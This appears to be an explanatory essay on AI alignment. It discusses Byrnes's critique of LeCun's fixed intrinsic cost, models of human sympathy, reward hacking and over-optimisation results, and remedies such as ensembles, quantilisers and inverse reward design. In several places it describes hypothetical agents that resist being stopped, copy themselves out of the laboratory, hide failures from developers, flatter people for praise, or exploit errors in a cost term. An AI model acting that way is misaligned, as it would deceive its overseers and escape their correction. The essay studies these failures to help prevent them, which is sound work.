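If the robot strapped people to beds and gave them a constant supply of heroin and morphine, and they kept thanking it in their delirium, the scene could get 10 for each of the first four questions and 0 for pain. That makes 40 points if all five questions have equal weight. A pleasant family dinner might get 6 for interaction, 6 for joy, 9 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, which makes 22.

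Byrnes doesn't predict this particular outcome. He notes that he isn't trying to get heroin, although his brain would presumably find it rewarding. *Reward Function Design* (2025), a later collection of his ideas, explains such cases by distinguishing the brain's fixed reward function from its learned forecast of reward. People judge plans by the forecast, so taking an addictive drug can seem bad to them even though the reward function would give it a high reward. Some people with an addiction even take medicines that make the drug less rewarding.

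LeCun's agent would have less of this protection. Its planner would apply the frozen network to the drugged household as soon as the world model predicted it, even if the robot had never experienced such a scene. The planner would rely on the critic, as Byrnes's account assumes people do, only for what happens after the end of the plan.

According to Byrnes, both trained parts would have to judge situations far from their training data, and the agent's search would lead it to the cases they get wrong. His example for the frozen network is an agent that enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger the score. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures trigger the score far more strongly than any real person. If people then try to stop the film, the agent has a reason to resist.

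The critic has the same weakness when an agent can invent new technology. The agent will consider many plans, some unlike anything in its past, and the critic may mistakenly forecast an unusually low cost for one of these. The agent will see that plan as a brilliant idea. Experience would correct the critic afterwards, but *Reward Function Design* points out that this is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself out of the laboratory.

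Byrnes sees some promise in adding a cost for unfamiliar situations but thinks the obvious versions would severely impair the agent's ability to learn and do research. The block-pulling filter that treated unfamiliar states as failures had a milder form of this problem.

### How much depends on the reconstruction

One commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not pixels. This weakens the film example, because a good world model would probably represent a film of happy people differently from happy people in the room. Byrnes agrees that the score might then generalise better, but expects labelling to get harder. If somebody feels physically well but is in distress, the right label may depend on whether the agent is representing the physical feeling or the distress, and raters can't tell which from a latent state, which is just a list of numbers.

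Developers could instead label the images and train the score on the latent states those images produce, as the Skittles researchers did. But distress, unlike spilled sweets, often isn't visible, so labels for it would be less reliable. Byrnes also asks how an immutable module would keep working as the latent states change.

Another commenter asked why LeCun would need labels if a model could learn from video to predict what people feel. Byrnes replied that a model trained on video predicts the next frame, not feelings. He said developers could add labels afterwards, but that this is standard practice and he had already assumed it.

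A third suggestion is that the score should predict not joy but how people today would judge the future that a plan leads to, if they were properly informed and free of coercion or manipulation. This would probably rule out the drugged household, whose occupants approve only once they are drugged. Byrnes agrees that the paper's proposal is easy to improve in such ways. But no sensor records the judgement that informed people would make, and the commenter concedes that an agent might understand this aim and still be hard to direct towards it.

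The five questions, the pixels and the online raters are therefore all replaceable, but other difficulties would affect almost any learned social score. The agent can change the signals the score is based on, for example by flattering people until they praise it. It may also be able to avoid those signals. Byrnes describes this weakness in human sympathy in *Social drives 1* (2025). Somebody upset by a friend's suffering can help, but can also look away, decide the friend is fine or come to see the friend as an enemy.

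A robot whose cost rises when it sees someone in pain could similarly lower that cost by leaving the room. LeCun's latent states can prevent this if the world model keeps track of people who are out of sight. The robot can then still predict that a child is crying next door, so leaving doesn't lower the cost.

Even if a social cost worked, the agent would have to weigh it against its other costs, and Byrnes describes an agent with both social and selfish drives as "torn". Sympathy can also conflict with people's long-term interests. A robot whose cost rises when a person is in pain may refuse to pull out that person's splinter unless it predicts enough of the later relief.

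In the comments, Byrnes separates two claims. One is that the paper's proposal would almost certainly lead to AIs that want to kill people. The other is that nobody has a proposal good enough to give strong reason to believe otherwise. His examples support the second claim much better. They show several ways a social score can fail, but the first claim also requires a very capable agent and a developer who builds the crude version without improving it.

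### Leventov's modified architecture

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replied in May 2023 with *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. H-JEPA is LeCun's hierarchical world model. Leventov thinks mixed motives could even be useful, because a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

He proposes an extra module, the Altruism Controller, to keep the social terms in balance with the others. It records how much the social terms usually contribute to the cost of a plan, compared with terms such as power use, in each kind of situation and at each level of planning. Saving energy will normally decide how the robot moves its elbow, but the happiness of the people around it should have more influence on its plan for the day. If social terms usually make up 70 per cent of the cost of a daily plan but only 10 per cent of the cost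 of a new one, the controller could make the agent reconsider at a higher level or have the configurator set it up differently.

This would take little computation, since the planner already computes the cost terms separately, and it could catch a robot that neglects people to save its battery. It would help less with the drugged household, because that plan would score very well on the social terms. To catch that case, the controller would have to detect that the situation was new, which Leventov also wants it to do.

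Leventov also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan reflects sound ethics, psychology and scientific reasoning. He concedes that people disagree about these subjects and that networks may not be able to learn them from examples. A commenter said they couldn't turn the idea into code even if only one person's opinions counted.

Leventov admits that the design provides no "ironclad guarantee". The controller could fail, or the robot could tamper with it. A robot that can tamper with its own controller can probably also tamper with its immutable cost, so he regards tampering as a separate unsolved problem for LeCun. He adds that other practical approaches to AI safety also lack proofs.

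### LeCun's answer

Byrnes asked LeCun to say plainly whether he considers the problem worth working on. LeCun doesn't appear to have commented under the critique, and his later reply to Hinton touches on the same subject but doesn't answer the question.

His more general defence is that engineers will refine guardrails as they build the systems, as they did with cars and jetliners. Byrnes considers a version of this argument, which holds that the position paper is an early vision, sketchy in every part, and that critics can help fill in the details. He replies that if a plan to breed a new intelligent species covered the question of whether the species would care about people in a few sentences, everyone should stop and settle that question before doing anything else.

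Refinement works when failures are visible and people survive them, as they would if a robot overheated some wax or left a room to avoid a crying child. It works less well if the agent can predict that its developers will change it after a failure, because it then has a reason to hide the failure. A jetliner has no such reason, so the analogy is weaker here. Adding labelled images of drugged people would fix only that case.

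### How sympathy might work in people

People sometimes care about each other, so some mechanism must make this possible. Byrnes proposed one in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and posted a revised version as a preprint in May 2026. He divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a mostly innate part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning. The steering part plays roughly the same role as LeCun's intrinsic cost.

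It also has the same problem with unlabelled information. The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so evolution couldn't have specified which pattern of activity would mean "my friend is in pain". Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this as follows. Suppose Ann sees her friend Ben wince.

1. **Detect a person.** Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that Ann is thinking of another person. Learned predictors can also switch it on when she only imagines Ben.
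2. **Ignore her own body.** For a fraction of a second, the signal draws her attention away from her own bodily feelings. Her model of feelings settles on whatever fits Ben instead, which is pain.
3. **Read the feeling.** Other predictors have learned from Ann's own experience which feelings go with displeasure. They now report displeasure.
4. **React.** Because the person signal is on, the steering part treats the displeasure as Ben's. It makes Ann feel bad if Ben is a friend and good if he is an enemy.

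The reaction is stronger if dealing with Ben feels important to her. A rough formula would be

reward = friendship × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

If Ben's apparent pleasure is −5, friendship is +1 and importance is 0.8, Ann's reward is −4. If he is an enemy, friendship is −1 and the reward is +4. *Social drives 1* gives the rewards different names depending on whether the other person is also thinking about Ann:

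| The other person is | Thinking about something else | Thinking about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy | Approval: she wants him to think well of her |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

This mechanism is appealing for a machine because it doesn't need people to rate anyone's joy. The agent's own feelings supply the labels, which it then applies to others. But those feelings would have to resemble human ones, because a robot that has experienced only a low battery and an overloaded arm has no basis for recognising grief.

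Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes says his confidence falls as the argument proceeds, and calls his examples of specific instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the person signal might be. He acknowledges that even the broad claim that the brain learns from rewards is controversial among neuroscientists. Experiments have found that rats help other rats they are friendly with and free them from restraints, but he notes that a simpler mechanism, such as a reward for hearing happy squeaks, could explain this.

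Readers have raised cases that don't fit easily. One reader, commenting on *Social drives 1*, cited a finding that it hurts more when a close friend outdoes us at something we care about, and asked why people feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. A reader commenting on *Social drives 2* objected that a wish for approval could keep people enforcing a social norm but couldn't have started the practice. Byrnes replied with a two-step account in which other causes start the behaviour.

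Beren Millidge proposes a rival theory in which empathy needs no special circuit. In his theory, the brain learns to predict its own rewards, and the prediction carries over to similar situations involving other people. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that one's own pain and someone else's aren't that similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge were right, an agent with LeCun's critic might develop some empathy without a social term, though it could also unlearn it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports Byrnes's division of the brain, but his detailed circuit needs experimental evidence. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes asks for maps of the brain's connections and other experiments to test his ideas.

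### From sympathy to a reward function

The same essay explains why he thinks ordinary rewards won't be enough. A penalty for lying is equivalent to a penalty for getting caught lying if the reward function registers only detected lies. Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He argues in *Reward Function Design* that such rewards eventually teach a capable agent to misbehave in secret. He thinks human social drives are different because they respond partly to what a person is thinking.

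By this definition, most of LeCun's intrinsic cost is behaviourist. It is computed from the latent state of the world, so it can depend on whether a child is crying, but not on whether the robot is planning to deceive the parents. Curiosity is an exception, because it depends on what the agent already knows.

In the July 2026 *Notes*, Byrnes considers copying sympathy and the wish for approval into a machine while leaving out schadenfreude and provocation. In the formula above, this would mean keeping friendship positive. He expects sympathy alone to lead back to the heroin problem, since it rewards the machine for people's pleasure whether or not they want to live that way. The wish for approval may counteract this. People often imagine how others would see them, and come to take pride in being honest or respecting other people's wishes even when nobody is watching.

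Praise, which LeCun lists as a drive, is a risky way to produce such pride. An agent rewarded for one person's approval can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because the approval depends on how honest it seems. Byrnes would rather give the agent an innate dislike of confusion and hope it comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He compares this to his own temperament and admits the plan looks convoluted.

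He also worries that human decency may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a far more powerful agent wouldn't face. He tentatively thinks pride can survive such an imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. Sympathy must also be strong enough to have an effect without overriding everything else. He thinks there must be a workable range but doesn't know where it lies. The agent must also recognise who deserves sympathy, or it might care about teddy bears and ignore people.

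To build these drives, developers would have to locate the agent's concepts of human emotions, make sure it uses them when it thinks about people, and connect them to the reward. Byrnes suggests using detectors for faces and speech, many hours of online video, and conversations in which people react to what the agent does. He has no code for the whole system. He writes of his favourite plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

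Some critics doubt that the reward is the right place to solve the problem. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that any single number, however cleverly designed, is unlikely to remain safe when a very capable agent optimises it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives needn't resemble ours, as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a chance to do something dangerous. This is easier to achieve than human sympathy, but the essay concedes that an agent with long-term goals may still find a harmful plan that its other motives don't rule out.

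The *Notes* also describe a dilemma about when training should stop. An agent that keeps learning from labels of good and bad will eventually reach situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant. If it stops learning, its old reactions lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable but leans towards continued learning.

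## How planning exploits errors in a cost term

Byrnes's drugged household is an extreme case of a problem that affects any imperfect cost term, even a simple one that estimates how far a knife is from a child. A plan can get a low score because it is safe or because the term underestimates its cost, and the planner can't distinguish the two cases. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one whose cost the term badly underestimates.

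### Selecting for errors

Suppose every plan the robot considers has a true guardrail cost of 5, which is dangerous, and the robot may carry out any plan that scores below 2. The term's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan then passes only if its error is below −3, which has a probability of 0.00135. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n plans passes is

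1 − (1 − 0.00135)ⁿ

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one passes | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 1.8 |

In a test on randomly chosen plans, this term would reject 99.9 per cent of them. But when a planner compares 1,000 plans, the term probably lets a dangerous one through.

In practice the errors won't be independent, because a network tends to make similar errors on similar plans. If all 1,000 plans had the same error, the chance that any would pass would be only 0.1 per cent, though if one passed, they all would. If half of the error's variance were common to all the plans, the chance would be about 17 per cent. So shared errors make random sampling safer than it appears in the table. But they also help a planner that improves its plan in small steps, because when neighbouring plans have similar errors,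 the planner can move from a slight underestimate to a larger one.

Real plans also differ in their true cost, so a low score is partly good news. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. Written for costs, with errors that average zero, it is

expected true cost = m + (score − m) · V / (V + N)

where m is the average true cost of the plans, V is the variance of their true costs and N is the variance of the errors. If m is 5 and both variances are 1, a plan that scores 2 has an expected true cost of 3.5. If N is 4, the expected true cost is 4.4.

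Under this formula, a longer search improves plans less than their scores suggest, but it never makes them worse on average, because a lower score still means a lower true cost on average. A longer search can make plans worse only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing as plans become less like the training data.

### Wrong rules, wrong estimates and adversarial plans

A term can misjudge a plan for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

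The specification may be wrong. If the rule measures the distance from the robot's gripper to the nearest person, and the blade sticks out 20 centimetres beyond the gripper, a plan can keep to the rule and still bring the blade too close. Somebody has to rewrite the rule to fix this. Better sensors or more training data won't help, because the term already measures exactly what the designer specified.

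Or the specification may be right but the network may have learned it badly. Perhaps the designer did ask for the distance to the blade, but few of the training images showed children lying on the floor, so the network overestimates their distance. More labelled images would probably fix this.

A third problem appears only when an optimiser searches for inputs: a network can be accurate on practically every scene that would occur by chance and still give absurd scores to the inputs the optimiser constructs. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show a mosaic of coloured blocks that they adjusted until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with 99 per cent probability. A planner adjusts actions instead of blocks, and might find a tilt of the arm that lowers the guardrail score without moving the blade. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal such inputs,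 since nobody would think to include them.

The error may also be in the world model, as when it fails to predict a collision. Wang and colleagues warn against automatically attributing a collision to the world model when the safety cost was wrong. They suggest testing whether the planner favors plans the model is uncertain about. If the plans it chooses are much more uncertain than the plans it considered, the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how safe the chosen plans are.

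### When a proxy can be exploited

An imperfect cost would be harmless if it never reversed the true order of two plans. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They compare a true reward with a *proxy*, the substitute that the agent optimises, and call the pair *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

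Here J₁ is a policy's average total under the true reward and J₂ is its average total under the proxy. The same definition works for costs if the signs are reversed.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values those two more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, so the pair is not hackable.

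Even the harmless proxy fails if the robot can choose its actions at random. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and 1 under the proxy. Always cleaning the attic, and cleaning the bedroom half the time, is worth an average of 1.5 both to the owner and under the proxy, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Suppose the policies available to the agent include every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. Then a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ordering of two policies must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

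They found that for any finite list of policies, there is a harmless proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, showing that the result fails if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, all lie on one line. Two rewards must then rank the policies in the same order or in exactly the opposite order, unless at least one of the rewards is constant along that line.

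These results are less alarming than they sound, because a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to stumble on. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than some reference policy. For the robot with the knife, the reference could be the way people usually carry one.

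*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to agents whose reward is right but whose world model is wrong. It proves that a model can reverse the true order of two policies under almost the same conditions as a proxy reward, and that a finite list of policies gives no general protection. But reversals larger than some tolerance ε are impossible if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the safe horizon is

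H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

where δ is the largest error in the model's probability for any next event. The horizon is measured as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

If δ is one percentage point and the tolerance ε is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. But if an injury costs 1, that tolerance allows reversals as large as an injury. With a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is less than four steps, and the model would have to be a hundred times as accurate to extend it to about 32. This is a worst-case bound, so a particular model may be safe over a longer horizon.

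### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how exploitation grows with search, using the GPT-3 family of language models. A network with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges, so the researchers could check the true, or "gold", score as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy networks, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this network's comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy. In one method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a simple planner samples n plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

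As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy and d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, when the software keeps the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model without a separate reward model.

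Proxies were harder to exploit if they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy more.

Gao and colleagues also estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels as optimisation proceeds. Under some simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the gold score. An immutable cost can't be retrained this way, because the designer has to collect all the labels before the agent starts planning.

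### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian and colleagues found the same rise and fall in planners that use learned world models. They tested the *cross-entropy method*, which doesn't need gradients. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator.

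In one task, the agent had to pass through a door in a wall, and DINO-WM predicted the results of its actions. The plan reached the goal in 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

At round 10, about 85 per cent of the predicted cost difference between two candidate plans appeared in their true costs. At round 20, only 44 per cent did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors. Many of these errors came from a mistake in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model's accuracy on held-out data looked normal, but the planner exploited the mistake by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning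 the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82 per cent.

This failure didn't affect every planner. Seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

Planners that use gradients seem to be more vulnerable. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance the agent actually reached in a maze. As the gradient planner worked, the predicted distance fell but the true distance didn't. The cross-entropy method had almost no such gap, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' result for the same maze but not with their results for the wall.

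Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the world model. The first added the gradient planner's own plans and their true results to the training data. This raised success in the maze from 68 to 88 per cent but made no difference in two other tasks. The second trained the model on slightly altered states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. This raised success to 98 per cent in the maze and from 80 to 96 per cent in the wall task, where the cross-entropy method reached 82 per cent. It also made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, but alterations that are too large make the model worse.

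*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. It blocks gradients through the world model's state inputs and keeps those through the actions, so the planner can't exploit the model's odd responses to small changes in state. But the planned states then no longer follow the true gradient of any cost.

The costs in these planning experiments measured distance to a goal. A guardrail term written as a hinge has an advantage over them because it is zero once a plan complies, so the planner gains nothing by trying to lower it further. The incentive to exploit the term's errors comes from the task. If the safe route is also the fastest, the planner gains nothing from those errors. If the fastest route passes the child, the best-scoring plan may well take that route and be wrongly scored as compliant. The term is therefore most likely to fail when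 the task favors an unsafe plan, which is the situation it was written for.

### Pessimistic scoring

One simple precaution is to lower the cost limit. If the robot accepts only plans that score below 1 instead of 2, the chance that at least one of 1,000 dangerous plans passes falls from 74 to 3 per cent. But the scores of harmless plans also contain errors, so the lower limit rejects 16 per cent of plans with a true cost of 0, up from 2 per cent.

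An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained for the same job, and a pessimistic planner uses the worst score any of them gives. With five networks, a dangerous plan passes only if all five badly underestimate its cost. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is less than one in a hundred trillion. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all five, the probability is about two in a million, and if they all make the same error, the ensemble is no better than one network. The planner again rejects some harmless plans, about 11 per cent of them with five independent networks.

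Tian and colleagues tried a related method on the wall task, penalising plans on which five world models disagreed. Success rose from 39 to 61 per cent, well short of the 82 per cent achieved by correcting the data. As with Seo and colleagues' filter, the networks can all make the same mistake. An ensemble also does not correct a wrong specification. For example, if all five networks are trained to measure the distance from the gripper, none will account for the blade.

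A more general form of pessimism is to plan for the worst world model in a set of plausible ones. The designer has to make the set large enough to include an accurate model of the real world, but not so large that every plan looks dangerous.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

A designer can also add a cost for unfamiliar states, much as Seo and colleagues' filter treated them as failures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that treats uncertain transitions as leading to a state the agent can never leave. MOReL's developers proved that the resulting policy is close to optimal.

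This works only if the predicted states look unfamiliar. A planner that has optimised its prediction to resemble the goal may produce one that looks ordinary. In Tian and colleagues' wall task, all but one of the failing plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real images were. Given one plan that worked and one that failed, the best novelty score identified the failure 56 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. On a task with a cube, the figure was 63 per cent.

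Tian and colleagues had more success by comparing predicted states with the actions meant to produce them. They trained a small network to estimate the total movement between two consecutive predicted states. The planner adds a penalty if this estimate differs from the movement it planned. On the wall task, success rose from 39 to 76 per cent, and the check added at most 3 per cent to planning time. But on one task where the planner already worked well, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The check detects only errors in the world model. If the model correctly predicts where the knife will go but the cost term misjudges the result, the check adds no penalty.

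A penalty for unfamiliar states also conflicts with LeCun's curiosity term. A designer who wants both would have to restrict the curiosity term to places where a mistake by the robot does little harm.

### Searching less

The planner could also compare fewer plans. In the opening example, comparing 10 plans instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of a dangerous pass from 74 to 1.3 per cent. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

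But a short search also misses good plans. When Tian and colleagues stopped the cross-entropy method at its best round on the wall task, it solved 56 per cent of problems, while the full search with their check solved 76 per cent. They could identify the best round only by using a simulator to see which plans worked. A household robot would need a stopping rule based on earlier tests, which may not suit a different kitchen. Replanning can make up for some of the loss. With each search limited to 10 rounds and a second plan allowed, the ordinary planner solved 88 per cent.

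A *quantiliser* limits optimisation in another way. The designer chooses a source of ordinary plans, such as a policy that imitates people. The quantiliser ranks plans from this source by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, such as the best 1 per cent. Skalse and colleagues mention it as an alternative to maximising a reward, and credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Taylor.

For example, suppose that one of a million ordinary plans is disastrous, but the cost term mistakenly gives it the best score. A planner that takes the best-scoring plan is certain to choose it. A quantiliser with q at 1 per cent picks at random from the 10,000 best-scoring plans, so it chooses the disaster with a probability of one in 10,000. In general, a quantiliser can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans. This limit holds whatever the errors in the cost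 term, even if nobody knows where they are.

The guarantee depends on the source being safe. If one ordinary plan in a hundred is disastrous, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent could choose a disaster every time. The guarantee also weakens if the robot quantilises each movement separately, because the factor of 100 can apply again at every step. The robot also gives up any plan much better than the ones people normally make, and finding such plans may be the reason for using a planner.

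### Treating the written cost as evidence

All these methods take the written cost as a statement of what the designer wants. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats it as evidence instead. The designer wrote the cost with certain situations in mind and presumably chose one that worked well in them. In other situations, the same words may not express what the designer wanted. The agent therefore considers several possible intentions and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

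P(intention | written cost) ∝ P(written cost | intention, test situations) · P(intention)

Suppose the designer wrote a penalty for carrying knives near children and tested it in a kitchen where knives were the only sharp objects. The designer may have been worried only about knives, or about sharp objects in general. Either worry would have led to the same penalty, so if the two were equally likely before we saw the penalty, they still are.

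Now the robot has to carry scissors. The task cost is 2 for the route past the child and 9 for the detour. If the designer was worried about sharp objects in general, passing the child adds 30. The robot goes past the child if it uses the written cost. Inverse reward design gives that route an expected cost of 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 17, so the robot takes the detour.

The result would be different if the test kitchen had contained scissors, because the designer's failure to mention them would then be evidence against a worry about all sharp objects. Suppose a designer with that broader worry would have forgotten to mention the scissors only one time in ten. The probability of the broader worry then falls to 9 per cent, the expected cost of passing the child falls to 4.7, and the robot takes the short route.

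Inverse reward design is the only one of these remedies aimed at a wrong specification. It requires a record of the situations the designer had in mind, a model of how designers make mistakes, and a list of possible intentions that includes the right one. A long list can make the robot too cautious to do anything, because almost every act is bad under some intention. The written rule can stay immutable, but the robot now interprets it instead of simply obeying it, so an inspector also has to check the method of interpretation. Inverse reward design also doesn't correct errors in perception, so if the network mistakes the scissors for a spoon, both intentions allow the short route.

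## How the trained parts can undo a fixed cost

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. But a fixed formula produces fixed behaviour only if its inputs, its weight and its influence on the agent's actions also stay the same, and in his design trained modules control all three. Perception, for example, is one of several parts that keep learning after the designer has fixed the cost, and it can make errors such as mistaking scissors for a spoon.

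### An encoder that keeps learning

The *encoder* is the network in the perception module that turns camera images into latent states. Suppose the latent state has only two numbers, the distances in metres from the knife blade to the nearest child and to the chopping board, in that order. The guardrail term is max(0, 1 − first number). After training on new video, the encoder outputs the two numbers in the opposite order.

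| Situation | Latent state before | Cost before | Latent state after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade near the child | (0.3, 2) | 0.7 | (2, 0.3) | 0 |
| Blade at the board, child far away | (3, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1, 3) | 0.9 |

The term now permits a blade 30 centimetres from a child and penalises chopping. The encoder has lost no information, and a world model trained along with it can predict as well as before. The training loss compares predicted latent states with actual ones, so swapping which number holds which distance doesn't change it. A developer who watched only the loss wouldn't notice anything wrong.

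A clean swap is unlikely, but smaller changes can have the same effect. *LACE* (2026), a paper on visual representations for robots, distinguishes the quality of features from their drift. Rotating all the latent states together preserves the relations between them but moves every state. A rotation by 30 degrees would turn the dangerous state (0.3, 2) into about (1.3, 1.6), and the guardrail term would again be zero.

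*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measured this kind of drift with probes, small models that read information from a larger network's internal activity. The probes became less accurate as the larger network continued training. A linear correction, fitted to the old and new activity for the same inputs, restored their performance in all nine cases and needed no labels. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. A robot's developers could fit such a correction by running the old and new encoders on the same images, but it can't recover information the new encoder no longer stores.

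Drift can also make a term's threshold wrong while leaving its ranking of states intact. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a concurrent study in which further training mostly shifted the probes' scores up or down. For example, the Skittles classifier treats negative scores as failures. If an update to its encoder adds 0.3 to every score, a spill that used to score −0.2 will score 0.1 and pass, even though it still ranks below the safe states.

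The concurrent study also shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be right for every update. Scores might rise because the encoder has drifted or because the robot has moved to a safer kitchen, so someone has to supply examples known to be dangerous.

### Hazards the encoder leaves out

An encoder may also stop representing a hazard, or never represent it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) points out that LeCun's training method gives the encoder no signal to keep a feature whose future is unpredictable, even if the right action depends on it. For example, a camera image doesn't show when a traffic light will turn red, but a delivery van has to stop when it does.

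*Predictive Closure* (2026) qualifies this claim. It trained encoders on artificial image sequences, with latent states too small to hold every feature. An unpredictable feature resembling a traffic light became easier to read from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting other features. But even highly predictable features could be poorly represented if they needed more space than the latent state had.

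A van trained in busy traffic would therefore probably represent the light, because the light helps predict when other cars will stop. On empty roads at night the light would help much less with prediction, so an encoder trained there would be less likely to represent it, even though the light still matters to a pedestrian who steps out on green.

As a remedy, LeCun proposes adding small networks that must predict important variables from the predicted latent state. If one of them has to predict the colour of the light, training pushes the encoder to keep that information. Someone still has to list the important variables, so the encoder may still drop information about a hazard nobody thought of.

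Another method trains the encoder to represent two states differently whenever their future rewards or costs differ. These costs have to come from labels or extra sensors, because a guardrail term computed only from the latent state can't detect information that the encoder left out.

*VJEPA* (2026) defines a latent state as adequate for planning if, given that state, the rest of the past adds no information about the task-relevant outcomes of any plan. Suppose a child crawled under the table a minute ago. If the latent state is the same as it would be without the child, no cost term can make the robot more careful. *VJEPA* argues that training can produce an adequate latent state, assuming one exists and the networks are flexible enough to learn it.

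### A world model that changes its forecasts

The intrinsic cost module assigns no cost to a danger that the world model doesn't predict. LeCun lists several reasons why predictions go wrong, including chance, hidden parts of the scene, limited sensors, information lost in encoding, an overly simple model and too little training data. More experience mainly helps with the last of these, and it can also make predictions worse.

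In the two-route example, suppose the child has a 10 per cent chance of running in front of the robot in the kitchen. With a task weight of 1 and a guardrail weight of 3, the total is 11 for the kitchen and 9 for the hall, so the robot takes the hall. The child then spends a month with her grandparents, and training on that month lowers the world model's estimate of the chance to 1 per cent. The kitchen's total falls to 2.9, so the robot will go through the kitchen on the day she comes home.

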